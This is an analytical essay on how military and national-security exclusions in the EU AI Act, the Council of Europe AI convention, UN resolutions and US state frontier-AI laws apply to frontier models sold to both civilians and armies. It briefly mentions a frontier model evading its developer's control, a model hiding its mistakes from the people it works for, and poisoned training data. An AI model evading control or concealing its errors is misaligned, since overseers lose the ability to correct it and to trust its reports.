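# Whether civilian-only AI safety rules hold when the same models serve militaries

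## What AI governance instruments say about military use

Most of the rules that governments have written for artificial intelligence (AI) leave armed forces out. The European Union's AI Act, the Council of Europe's AI treaty and the resolution behind the United Nations' new scientific panel on AI all have clauses that do this. Diplomats have written similar clauses for other technologies for decades. AI differs in that armed forces often buy the same product as everybody else. A company trains one large model and sells access to it to students, banks and defence ministries, sometimes with different limits for different customers. Whether a rule that exempts the defence ministry also affects the model that the student uses depends largely on what exactly the rule exempts.

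### Models, systems and uses

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. California, New York and Illinois define the term with a measurable threshold of more than 10^26 arithmetic operations in training, including later fine-tuning. The EU uses a broader term, general-purpose AI model, for any model that can do many kinds of task and that companies can build into many products. Such models are dual-use, meaning that people can use them for both civilian and military purposes. A safety norm is a shared expectation, binding or voluntary, about how developers test, limit, monitor or report on a model.

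Much of the legal argument depends on the difference between a model, a system and a use. A model is the trained network. An AI system is a product or tool built around a model, such as a chat app, a program that ranks job applicants, or software that proposes targets to an artillery officer. A use is what somebody does with the system. People often use these terms interchangeably. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, for example, describes frontier models as "large, general-purpose AI systems". This is usually harmless, but the distinction matters in a scope clause, because lawmakers who exempt a use or a system have not necessarily exempted the underlying model.

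### The EU AI Act

Article 2(1) of the EU AI Act covers every provider that places an AI system or a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. It also covers deployers in the EU, which are organisations that use an AI system under their own authority.

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act leaves member states' powers over national security untouched. It also exempts AI systems to the extent that they are marketed, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". A system that is not on the EU market is also exempt if its output is used in the EU exclusively for those purposes, as with an intelligence tool that an allied force runs on servers abroad. The exemptions apply to any type of entity, so a private contractor that runs a targeting system is exempt in the same way as the army that hired it.

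The military exclusion names only AI systems, whereas paragraphs 6 and 8 of the same article, on products for scientific research and testing before release, refer to "AI systems or AI models". The natural reading is that the exclusion removes the rules on the system but not those on the model's supplier. However, the opening sentence of paragraph 3 is not limited to systems, and a government could cite it against any duty that interfered with its security services.

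Recital 24 of the EU AI Act suggests that the Act's exemption for "exclusively" military systems is less strict than the word implies. (Recitals explain an EU law; courts use them as guidance, but they create no duties of their own.) Read literally, "exclusively" would bring a product under the Act, including its military use, if it had even one civilian customer. Under the recital, a provider that sells a system for both military and civilian purposes must comply with the Act, but military use of that system remains exempt. If an army adopts a system sold for civilian purposes, with or without changes, that use is also exempt. A military system used for policing or humanitarian work, even temporarily, comes under the Act, and whoever uses it that way must make sure it complies.

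Read together with "where and in so far", this suggests that "exclusively" applies to each activity and not to the product as a whole. On that reading, the provider is responsible for the civilian activity, but nobody is responsible under the Act for the military one. This seems the best reading, though the first sentence of the recital states the exclusion without the word "exclusively", which leaves it unclear how much the word matters.

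The Council's negotiating position on the EU's AI Act, reached on 18 November 2022, exempted AI for the military, the defence sector and national security, as several governments had wanted, according to the Brussels news agency Agence Europe. Legislators have since amended Article 2 of the Act, for instance by adding a paragraph on overlap with other product-safety laws, but they left the military exclusion unchanged. The official reasons for the exclusion are that the EU treaties reserve national security to the member states and that international law is better suited to regulating lethal force.

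### The Council of Europe convention

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (Council of Europe, 2024) contains two exemptions for states in Article 3, one broader than the other. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU and larger than it, opened the convention for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024.

Under paragraph 2, a party "shall not be required" to apply the convention to AI activities that protect its national security interests. A state may still apply the convention to its intelligence service. If it does not, the exemption still rests on the presumption that the service acts consistently with international law, including human rights obligations, and respects democratic institutions. Under paragraph 4, matters relating to national defence "do not fall within the scope" of the convention, with no option to include them and no conditions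 on the exclusion. A government that wanted the same standards for its army would have to adopt them domestically.

According to the treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), the drafters copied the defence wording from the organisation's founding Statute, which excludes national defence from the organisation's remit. The clause therefore reflects an old limit on what the Council of Europe may discuss, and doesn't show that the negotiators considered military AI and decided to exclude it. The report adds that international law still applies to AI in defence.

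The report is more helpful than the convention on dual-use systems. It reads the national security exemption as applying only "if and insofar" as an activity relates to national security, so a dual-use system stays under the convention when someone intends to use it for other purposes. The report does not say the same about national defence. It also states that it is not an authoritative interpretation, so it would not bind a state that preferred a wider exemption.

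*Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024), a commentary on the international law blog Opinio Juris, calls paragraph 2 a "blanket exemption". That is too strong because the exemption is conditional, although the paragraph does not specify who checks whether a state meets the condition. The label would fit paragraph 4 better.

### Two tracks at the United Nations

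UN member states decided to create an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance when they adopted the Global Digital Compact in September 2024. Negotiations over the terms began in New York in January 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, and negotiators tightened the military clause twice that summer.

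The second revision of the UN General Assembly's *Terms of Reference and Modalities* mentioned military use only in passing, when it described the Compact as a set of commitments and actions "to be undertaken in the non-military domain". Because the phrase described the Compact rather than the new Panel, a delegate could have argued that the Panel was free to examine military AI.

Revision 3 of the UN General Assembly draft resolution, dated 24 June 2025, stated that the resolution now focused on AI outside the military domain and "does not touch" the development or use of AI for military ends. Digital Watch listed this among the draft's key changes. But the limit applied to the resolution itself, which is not quite the same as limiting the Panel and the Dialogue it would create. Those bodies would keep working long after the vote.

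The negotiators addressed this in the fourth revision of the UN General Assembly text, on 17 July, which limits the resolution "as well as the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue" to the "non-military domain". The Assembly adopted almost exactly those words on 26 August in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025).

The final clause is in the preamble, not among the numbered decisions, and it does not define the non-military domain. Revision 3 excluded the "development" of AI for military purposes as well as its use, while the adopted text refers only to AI "for military purposes". The Panel's 40 members must assess the "opportunities, risks and impacts" of AI once a year. Dropping "development" probably helps them when a company trains a model for the general market and an army later buys it, because they can study the model as a civilian product without breaching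 the exclusion.

The UN General Assembly addresses military AI separately. On 24 December 2024, it adopted resolution 79/239, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2024), which came through its disarmament committee. The resolution affirms that international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, applies to military AI at every stage of its life, from "pre-design" through development, testing, sale and procurement to decommissioning. It "does not cover artificial intelligence in the civilian domain".

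A model used by both civilians and militaries falls under both tracks, and neither resolution has a rule for it. If researchers found that a frontier model hides its mistakes from the people it works for, the Panel could report this as a civilian risk. The risk of the same fault in a command post would fall to the disarmament track, where resolution 79/239 encourages states to hold exchanges and asks the Secretary-General to collect their views, but sets up no scientific body to investigate. It is also unclear when a commercial training run becomes part of the "life cycle" of a military capability, though it may do so retroactively when an army signs a contract for the model.

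### US state laws and company commitments

Three US states, California, New York and Illinois, have enacted oversight laws for frontier AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's came first, in September 2025. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's governor signed its bill on 6 July 2026, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). The Illinois law takes effect on the same day as New York's, with some duties starting a year later.

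All three put duties on developers. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish, and then follow, a "frontier AI framework" for managing catastrophic risk. Frontier developers of any size must publish a transparency report with each new model and must report critical safety incidents. Catastrophic risk has a narrow meaning. It is a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident in which a frontier model does one of these things:

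- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be a serious crime in a human, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes any risk from "lawful activity of the federal government". The phrase appears in AGORA's copy of the California act, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), in the bill text of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and in the engrossed bill of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley, lists it in New York's final law too. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, California legislators added this exemption and several others by amendment while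 narrowing the bill.

Unlike the European military exclusion, these provisions exempt a particular actor, the federal government. The exemption covers the tax authority as much as the air force, and it does not cover foreign armies.

The exclusion for lawful federal activity is also narrower than it may seem. A model that the Pentagon buys is still a frontier model, and its developer still needs a framework for it. Handing a model to a customer "for use" counts as deployment, so a substantially modified version for a government customer would seem to need its own transparency report, though all three texts allow redactions for national security. Reportable incidents include "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury", with no exception for federal users. Courts may one day have to decide whether a model that escapes control on a military network is a risk "from" lawful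 federal activity, because the deployment is such an activity but the escape is hardly something the government does.

California's act has a second and potentially larger exception. According to the AGORA copy, the act does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with the terms of a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer, so a secrecy clause in a defence contract could override the duty to report an incident. The New York State Legislature text has no such exception. Both it and the Illinois General Assembly bill define a "person", and therefore a developer, by listing private and other nongovernmental bodies, so neither would cover a defence department that trained its own frontier model.

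Illinois adds a yearly audit by an independent third party, starting in 2028, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes as having "no analog in California or New York law." Under the engrossed bill, auditors see unredacted versions of what the developer published, subject to security measures that the developer may impose to protect national security. In principle, auditors could therefore read passages about government customers that are redacted from the public versions.

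Voluntary company commitments are harder to classify because they share no common text. California's legislature found that the major developers had already voluntarily adopted safety frameworks, but that not all of their reporting was "consistent and sufficient". A company that writes its own framework can include military customers, exempt them or not mention them, and it can revise the framework later. The state laws reduce that freedom somewhat, since a large developer must now follow its published framework and publish a justification for any material change.

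| Instrument | What it excludes | Kind of exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | AI systems in so far as their purpose is exclusively military, defence or national security | A use |
| Council of Europe convention, Art. 3(2) | Activities that protect national security, if a party so chooses | A use |
| Council of Europe convention, Art. 3(4) | Matters relating to national defence | A whole subject |
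| UN General Assembly resolution 79/325 | The military domain | A whole subject |
| UN General Assembly resolution 79/239 | The civilian domain | A whole subject |
| California SB 53 | Risk from lawful federal activity; duties in strict conflict with a federal contract | An actor |
| New York RAISE Act | Risk from lawful federal activity; government bodies as developers | An actor |
| Illinois act (engrossed bill) | Risk from lawful federal activity; government bodies as developers | An actor |
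| Company frameworks | No common rule | Varies by company |

### One model, three buyers

Suppose a company trains one frontier model and sells it in the EU to the public as a chat app, to a defence ministry inside a tool that ranks job applicants, and to a classified unit inside software that proposes targets.

The chat app is a straightforward case. The company has the duties of a model provider, which include technical documentation and, for the most capable models, an assessment of systemic risks. It also has the duties that apply to the app as an AI system, such as telling people that they are dealing with a machine.

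The recruitment tool is harder to classify. The Act lists hiring as a high-risk use, so if a bank bought this tool, both the vendor and the bank would take on substantial obligations. If the ministry buys it, those obligations depend on whether hiring is a "defence purpose", a term that neither Article 2 nor Recital 24 defines. Ranking candidates for the infantry looks like defence, but ranking candidates for the ministry's payroll office looks like what every other public employer does.

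If the vendor also offers the tool to banks, the tool has a civilian purpose, and under the EU AI Act's recital the vendor must comply with the Act even if the ministry's use is excluded. If it built the tool only for the ministry, whether the Act applies to the vendor depends on the meaning of "defence".

The Act plainly does not apply to the targeting software or to the unit that operates it. Whether it applies to the model inside the software is less clear. The company has already placed that model on the EU market through the chat app, and nothing in the exclusion cancels the duties this created. If the company then trains a special variant and delivers it only to the classified unit, the text does not settle whether those duties extend to the variant. If the police later borrow the software to find a suspect, they would be using it outside the exempt purposes and would have to make it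 comply with the Act.

The Council of Europe convention normally covers defence ministries because they are public authorities, but it exempts "matters relating to national defence". That phrase is looser than the EU's, and a ministry could fairly argue that it includes hiring soldiers. California's act does not distinguish between hiring and targeting. It excludes catastrophic risks from lawful federal activity, which covers both uses when the buyer is the US Department of Defense. The exclusion does not apply when the buyer is a European ministry, so a large developer has to include catastrophic risks from that sale in its framework.

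### Three views of the exclusion

Critics argue that the military exclusion weakens the remaining rules, because developers and governments will not keep to a standard for a shared model when some of the model's most powerful customers can ignore it. Defenders argue that the exclusion is justified because international humanitarian law and national authorities are better suited to governing armed forces than civilian AI rules are. Others think the exclusion matters less than either side thinks, because the duties placed on developers shape the model before any military receives it.

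## The case that the exclusion weakens safety rules

Critics of the military exclusion think safety rules lose much of their point when they skip a technology's most dangerous uses. In the Today in the Markets op-ed *Military is the missing word in AI safety discussions*, Marietje Schaake of Stanford's Cyber Policy Center asked how meaningful political talk about AI safety can be if it leaves those uses out. Bree Megivern, a fellow at the think tank Defense Priorities, wrote after the 2024 Seoul AI summit that unless leaders regulate military AI, their "overall efforts for AI safety will be ineffective". In *Governing Military AI Amid a Geopolitical Minefield*, Csernatoni (2024) called the lack of a global framework a "perilous regulatory void". Csernatoni also thinks the case for leaving military AI to national governments is weakening, because its effects cross borders and EU states already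 run joint defence programmes.

Critics of the exclusion propose different remedies. Korff (2022), in *Opinion on the implications of the exclusion from new binding European instruments*, found "no justification" for the military exemption in the draft EU AI Act. He would put military and dual-use systems under the same conditions as the Act's high-risk systems and ban those whose decisions nobody can explain. AI Now Institute's *Safety and War* argues for a moratorium on military AI until there is evidence that it is safe enough. Romansky (2025), in *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures Around Artificial Intelligence*, would have the EU harmonise its civilian and military rules because armies buy much of their AI from the civilian market.

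The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), which published Korff's opinion, had itself asked for less. Its *Artificial Intelligence Act Amendments*, a drafting-stage proposal endorsed by European Digital Rights, Access Now and other groups, kept a military exclusion but narrowed it. ECNL pointed out that the EU treaties never define "military purposes", which leaves it unclear whether the term covers soldiers scanning faces and reading emotions on a peacekeeping mission. ECNL wanted to exempt only "operations having military or defence implications" that military forces carry out under the EU's common foreign and security policy. National security would get no blanket exemption. States would have to show that each exemption was necessary and proportionate, and EU law would still apply to activities it already covered.

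Legislators instead exempted military, defence and national security purposes. Governments were never likely to accept ECNL's wording because, read literally, it exempts the EU's joint missions but not an army's purely national operations.

The argument that excluding military uses weakens the rules for civilian uses, as well as leaving military uses uncovered, combines five causal claims. People often treat evidence for one claim as evidence for another, so it helps to consider each separately.

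### The riskiest uses go uncovered

This claim holds only if military uses are among the most dangerous uses of AI and no other rules cover them. Even then, it establishes only that there is a gap. To show that the gap weakens civilian rules, a critic must also show that it changes how developers build or test the model that civilians also use.

*Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024) details the danger of using foundation models (roughly, general-purpose AI models) for intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance, which armed forces call ISTAR. Companies train commercial models on large amounts of personal information that they scrape from the web or buy from data brokers. An army that adapts such a model can draw on that information to identify and track people, so data collected for advertising may help compile a target list. A hostile state can use the same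 commercial model and may be able to extract some of the training data just by querying it.

Khlaaf and colleagues argue that policymakers missed this because they fixated on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The later US state laws tend to support their argument, since they define catastrophic risk to include such weapons but not surveillance or the choice of targets.

In 2024, much of the evidence on military use of foundation models consisted of sales pitches, such as a Microsoft proposal to use images from OpenAI's DALL-E to help Pentagon computers find targets. The deadliest example Khlaaf and colleagues give is Lavender, an Israeli program that flagged suspected militants in Gaza, but they acknowledge that it is not a foundation model. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) reports that large language models have since been used to identify and prioritise targets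 in Iran.

Opinio Juris adds that frontier labs set most of their own safety standards, and that the tests they run before selling a model cover neither international law nor military decision support. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) addresses that gap with a benchmark based on the US military's Law of War, Rules of Engagement and Joint Ethics Regulation. The 21 models in the study varied substantially in how well they followed these rules. This is good evidence of a gap, but it also complicates the case for extending civilian rules to armies, because making a targeting unit's software pass civilian safety tests would achieve little if those tests don't cover proportionality.

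One counterargument is that other laws still apply. The law firm CMS points out that international humanitarian law governs hostilities whether or not the AI Act does. A post on Verfassungsblog argues that other EU laws, and the difficulty of telling national security from public security, may limit the Act's exemption in practice. Cheverton (2025), in *Second-Order Impacts of Civil Artificial Intelligence Regulation on Defense*, argues that civilian regulation affects defence anyway.

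Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) argue in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that no binding standards govern how armies design, validate or deploy military AI. They propose extra oversight for systems that meet two conditions. The system must depend on machine learning that brings AI-specific risks, such as drifting after deployment or failing in unfamiliar terrain, and that machine learning must help to decide or advise on lethal force, with or without a human in the loop. The test would cover software that proposes artillery targets but not the same ministry's recruitment tool. They would also ban AI from nuclear launch decisions and from commanding human soldiers. This seems a better way to fill the gap than extending the EU AI Act to military systems, though it concedes much of the case for the exclusion, namely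 that armies need rules of their own.

### Lower standards spread back to civilian products

The critics have to show that standards for military AI are falling and that something carries the lower standards into civilian life. The evidence for the first claim is much better than the evidence for the second.

Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, blame AI companies and some AI safety organisations for weakening risk thresholds. In established safety engineering, a risk threshold is the level of risk above which somebody has to act. It reflects how much harm a society will tolerate, and engineers have to show that a system stays below it. The nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr, who had worked on the Manhattan Project, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, comparable to the risks people accept in ordinary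 life. Starr developed this approach during an arms race with the Soviet Union, so Khlaaf and West see no reason why a race with China should excuse dropping thresholds now.

One example of a threshold is the Safety Integrity Level (SIL), a four-step scale for how reliably a protective function must work. Suppose a chemical tank would overheat dangerously once every ten years without protection, and the regulator will tolerate one such accident every 50,000 years. The automatic shutdown must then cut the risk by a factor of 5,000, so it may fail at most once in every 5,000 times the plant needs it. That requires SIL 3, which covers factors from 1,000 to 10,000. SIL 1, the lowest level, allows failure 1% to 10% of the time, so a component that gave the right answer 95% of the time would only reach SIL 1.

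The US military's own safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, grades each hazard by severity and probability. In conference slides from NDIA, the US defence industry's association, a catastrophic hazard still counts as a medium risk when it is "improbable", which generally means less than one in a million. Khlaaf and West say that American thresholds came largely from broad democratic deliberation. But according to NDIA slides on the standard's history, a committee took the one-in-a-million figure from the munitions world, partly because it "seemed" out of reach.

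Khlaaf and West argue that AI developers have replaced such thresholds with much looser standards while keeping the same terms. A safety case is traditionally a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular job in a particular setting. AI companies now use the term for arguments that a model will not undermine its developer's safety measures or cause a catastrophe, often without specifying a numerical threshold or a setting. A military official who hears "safety case" may assume that the model has met the traditional standard. General benchmarks don't establish that a model is safe for a particular use either. Aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design for particular conditions, and Khlaaf and West think a model for command and control needs the same kind of certification.

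Khlaaf and West's argument about military AI is strong, but it only partly supports the case against the exclusion. By their account, defence standards used to be demanding, and they became so without civilian AI law. A legal exclusion does little harm while armies keep strict standards of their own, but it matters more once they relax them, because civilian law then provides no backstop.

The Pentagon has given critics some reason to think this is happening. According to War on the Rocks, the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy set up a Barrier Removal Board that can waive non-statutory testing requirements, and it required the department to adopt frontier models within 30 days of release. Khlaaf told DefenseScoop that the department had also halved the office that oversees operational testing. The Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* describes sharp cuts to the testing of major weapons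 and to assessments of civilian harm.

There is little evidence that any of this affects civilian products. Khlaaf and West say that it "may" set a precedent for policing, energy and border control, because military and civilian safety standards are closely linked. Their source for that link is a 2018 presentation called *Nato use of civil standards*, whose title suggests that civilian standards influence military ones. A supplier could affect civilian products more directly by loosening its model's safeguards for an army and then letting the change reach the public version, but a contract for fewer refusals does not show that this has happened.

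Militaries also have selfish reasons to keep standards high. In The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down Our Red October Moment for AI*, a former chief AI officer of a US intelligence agency urges the Pentagon to hold frontier models to rigorous existing standards. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026) treats alignment, meaning whether a model does what its users intend, as a national security problem in its own right.

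In 2024, Khlaaf and colleagues wrote that it may be necessary to "insulate" military AI from commercial foundation models, mainly for security reasons. Attackers can plant malicious examples in web data that companies later use for training. Companies also cannot trace all the data and human labour behind a model, although military systems normally require such a record. Khlaaf has since said, in AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, that commercial models pose a much greater safety and security threat than purpose-built military ones.

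The 2024 paper is more cautious. It concedes that military-only models would still be inaccurate and leak data, and it asks policymakers to assess whether anyone could build them without commercial sources. If a company built a model only for an army and never placed it on the EU market, the Act's duties for model providers would probably not apply to the company. Separating the models would better protect civilian standards from military pressure, but the military model would be subject to fewer rules than the shared one is today.

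### Secrecy stops others learning from failures

A civilian developer can learn from a failure in a military command post only if the fault lies in something that civilians and the military both use, and if the failure becomes public. The exclusion is responsible for keeping such failures secret only if ending the exclusion would make armies or their suppliers disclose them.

Critics can easily document the secrecy around military AI. AI Now Institute describes two layers of it, with companies concealing how they develop their models and armies classifying how they use them. In *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, an OpenAI insider writes that classified settings can make abuse much harder to detect, and doubts that the public would have learned of overreach by the US National Security Agency without Edward Snowden's leaks. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty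 AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) left defence out of its survey partly because governments often don't publish their rules for military AI, so researchers can't tell whether a rule is secret or doesn't exist.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues also warn of harm to civilian research. As the gap between civilian and military AI narrows, governments have more reason to restrict what scientists publish and where they travel, and university laboratories may come under classification rules. The researchers want institutions to disclose military funding and to involve students and young researchers in classified work only if they opt in.

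The claim would be confirmed if a military kept a model failure secret and the same failure later occurred in civilian use. Public sources are unlikely to contain such a case whether the claim is true or false, so the claim is very hard to test.

The best reply is that armies would keep secrets with or without Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act. Korff's remedy therefore goes well beyond deleting the exclusion, and would open test results, data and algorithms to independent scientists with no exception for national security. Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose something governments might actually accept, in which states would agree on shared validation standards and each would test its own systems with its own staff, so none would have to reveal sensitive details. Outsiders would then learn what to test for, but not necessarily what had failed.

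The exception for federal contracts in California's law is the clearest case of an exclusion that could itself suppress information. If it blocked a report that a model had escaped its user's control, the public would not learn about a fault that the civilian version might share.

### Exempt systems return to civilian use

This claim holds only if there is a market for second-hand military technology and the checks made when that technology returns to civilian use miss faults that ordinary civilian development would have caught.

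Justinas Lingevičius, a political scientist at Vilnius University, argues in *Tracing Military AI in the EU* (Ideas on Europe) that the EU presents AI as a civilian, market matter and sidelines its military uses even as it funds defence programmes. Besliu (2026), in *Europe’s AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*, quotes Lingevičius as saying that the exemption leaves military AI "largely outside regulation" while the line between civilian and military uses blurs. Some companies sell to both armies and police forces. Lingevičius also asks which military systems a company may repurpose, how, and for which civilian fields. Recital 24 of the Act covers systems with both military and civilian purposes, so the further complaint that the Act does not explicitly address dual-use systems is too strong.

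Another critic in Besliu's article, Frank Slijper of the Dutch peace organisation PAX, warns that a military system trained on classified or biased data, or on data that people never consented to share, may not meet EU standards when it is repurposed. Aljosa Ajanovic of European Digital Rights, also cited in the article, thinks a check at that stage comes too late, because regulators can no longer fully examine how the developers collected data or what they assumed.

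Some systems move from military or national security use into civilian use. ECNL points to Pegasus, spyware nominally meant for national security that police forces allegedly used as well. In sUAS News' *The Drone in the Room* (2026), a consultant to the drone industry describes sensors that protect an airbase and that companies also sell to stadiums and prisons. The consultant warns clients that the AI Act then applies, even if they think of their work as security. The sensor example therefore shows both that systems cross over and that the law still applies when they do.

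The best reply to the claim that the exclusion weakens safety rules is that even brief civilian use brings a military system under the Act. Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify made this point to Besliu, adding that defence systems already face procurement and certification standards that are "de facto mandatory". If a system covered by the Act is high-risk, its provider must document the training data, and a provider that cannot do so because the data are classified should fail that requirement.

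Whether authorities would notice is less certain. The European Defence Fund has put €18 million into FaRADAI, a project on AI for military settings with little data, and €13.5 million into EU-GUARDIAN, which automates responses to cyber incidents on military networks. Both involve companies that also develop dual-use products. The European Commission told Besliu that the fund's role ends with research and development, and no EU body tracks the systems afterwards. HENSOLDT, one of the companies, says it has not deployed its mission computers or military sensors for civilian purposes.

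The problem is probably more serious for purpose-built tools such as face recognition than for frontier models, which mostly move from civilian to military use rather than the reverse. Companies usually release these models to the public before an army adopts them, so the civilian duties apply first.

### Rival states discount rules that bind only civilians

For the exclusion to weaken safety rules abroad, other governments would have to hold back from setting their own limits because a law like the EU AI Act exempts armies. Schaake argues that the EU and the United States "lack the moral authority" to urge restraint on other countries' armies while they have no binding rules for their own. Romansky writes that some states do not want to restrict themselves while "untethered rivals" take full advantage of AI, and that secrecy makes it hard for them to judge what those rivals can do.

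Both arguments concern limits on military AI and explain why talks on those limits stall. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* reports that the United States and China sent much smaller delegations to this year's military AI summit in Spain than to the 2024 summit in South Korea. Neither argument shows that governments take civilian rules less seriously because armies are exempt. If anything, the survey of twenty jurisdictions suggests the opposite. Military exclusions like the EU's recur across its sample, and those governments still wrote civilian rules. The exclusions may even have made those rules easier to pass.

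Extending a safety rule to a country's own military might do little to reassure its rivals. A government that cannot check how a rival's military uses AI has little more reason to trust a promise that covers that military than one that exempts it. cep's *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI* argues that closing the military gap requires commitments that other states can verify.

The claim that the exclusion weakens safety rules is more plausible for frontier models than for AI in general, because civilians and militaries use the same frontier models. A government that expects a rival's army to get the newest model with few restrictions has a motive to regulate its own developers less strictly, and any rule it relaxed for them would also affect the version the public uses. That would be a real drawback of the exclusion, but so far critics have supported the claim more with reasoning about incentives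 than with actual cases.

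## The case that the exclusion is justified

Defenders of the military exclusion can argue that the EU should not regulate armies, that governments would not have agreed to civilian rules without the exclusion, or that armies already have better rules of their own. None of these arguments requires showing that armies use AI safely. The last matters most, because if it is true, the gap critics object to is much smaller.

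### Who may regulate armies

Recital 24 of the EU AI Act gives different reasons for excluding defence and national security. For defence, it cites Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which leaves national security to the member states, and the special character of national and common defence policy. Since international law governs that policy, the recital concludes that it is "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI used with lethal force and for other military AI. For national security, the recital cites Article 4(2) again, along with operational needs and national rules, but not international law. The only alternative it offers for a domestic intelligence service is therefore its own government's rules.

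The argument that the EU lacked the power to regulate military AI is strong for military operations. The EU treaties bar the EU from passing legislation under its common foreign and security policy, so it could hardly have put rules of engagement into a product-safety law. The argument is weaker for suppliers. The EU has had a directive on defence procurement since 2009, based on its power to regulate the single market. In 2021, in a case brought by a Slovenian soldier, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that EU working-time law can apply to soldiers' ordinary duties, though not to military operations. The treaties therefore probably allowed some duties on companies that sell AI to armies, but legislators chose not to impose them.

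International law also suits some military uses of AI better than others. Under international humanitarian law, attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians, must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage they expect, and must take feasible precautions, such as verifying the target. The AI Act has no comparably detailed rules on attacks. But humanitarian law does not help regulate software that a defence ministry uses to rank payroll clerks, and the recital's phrase "other AI systems" could easily include such software.

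### What the exclusion bought

The political argument is that a weaker agreement is better than none. The UN offers a comparison, because member states decided on civilian and military AI within a few months of each other. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) reports that the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, on the civilian Panel and Dialogue, without a vote in August 2025. In December the Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI by 167 votes to 5 and one on autonomous weapons by 164 to 6. The United States, Russia and Israel voted against both.

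A Panel with a military mandate would therefore probably have faced a vote and American opposition, but it would probably still have passed, since the General Assembly does not need consensus. On this evidence, the exclusion secured unanimity rather than the Panel itself, though unanimity still has some value to a body that can only advise. The comparison is imperfect because the Panel's reports do not prescribe policy, which also made it easier to accept, and because the United States had voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons as recently as 2024. Bruun and colleagues attribute the later American reversal partly to the change of administration.

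The political argument is stronger for the EU AI Act. As few as four member states can block an EU law if they represent enough of the population, and several governments wanted the exclusion. We can't know whether a narrower clause would also have passed. The political argument is that the exclusion was a worthwhile compromise, so someone can accept it and still think the exclusion weakens the rules that remain.

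### Weapons reviews and the US directive

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, is the closest thing in the law of war to a safety check before release. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Military lawyers ask, for example, whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering and whether soldiers can direct it at a specific military target. For a weapon that uses AI to recognise vehicles, they need to know how often the software mistakes an ambulance for an armoured car. The review is mainly about the use of force, but it requires examining some properties of the model.

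However, each state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the results. The United States has not ratified the Protocol, although the Pentagon reviews the legality of weapons under its own policy. A language model that summarises intelligence reports is also not obviously a weapon, means or method of warfare, so a state could adopt one without any review. Lawyers who did review such a model would ask whether its use was lawful, so a tendency to conceal mistakes would matter to them only if it could lead to unlawful attacks. A civilian safety tester would want to know about it regardless.

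The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon reissued in January 2023. It requires developers to design weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It also requires hardware and software verification, realistic testing and, for some autonomous weapons, approval by senior officials before development and again before fielding. Because the testing requirements cover the software itself as well as how soldiers use it, the directive is the best example of a military rule that governs a product's properties.

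The directive covers only weapons, though, and defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Software that proposes a target to an officer falls outside this definition, even if the officer approves the proposal within seconds. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) says the push to integrate AI into weapons has exposed the lack of any agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. The Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board can also probably waive the directive's testing requirements, because they are not set by statute.

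### The talks on autonomous weapons

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. A group of government experts has led this work since 2017. Its mandate for 2024 to 2026 was to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument", and it left open whether the instrument would be binding.

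The experts agreed that international humanitarian law applies to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. Support also grew for a two-tier approach, in which states would ban autonomous weapons that cannot be used in compliance with humanitarian law and restrict the rest. States struggled to decide which weapons belong in each tier, and even what counts as an autonomous weapon. India, Japan and Singapore wanted to cover only weapons that can identify, select and engage targets, partly to keep guided missiles out of the talks. Most other states thought that including the ability to identify targets in the definition might make its scope too narrow.

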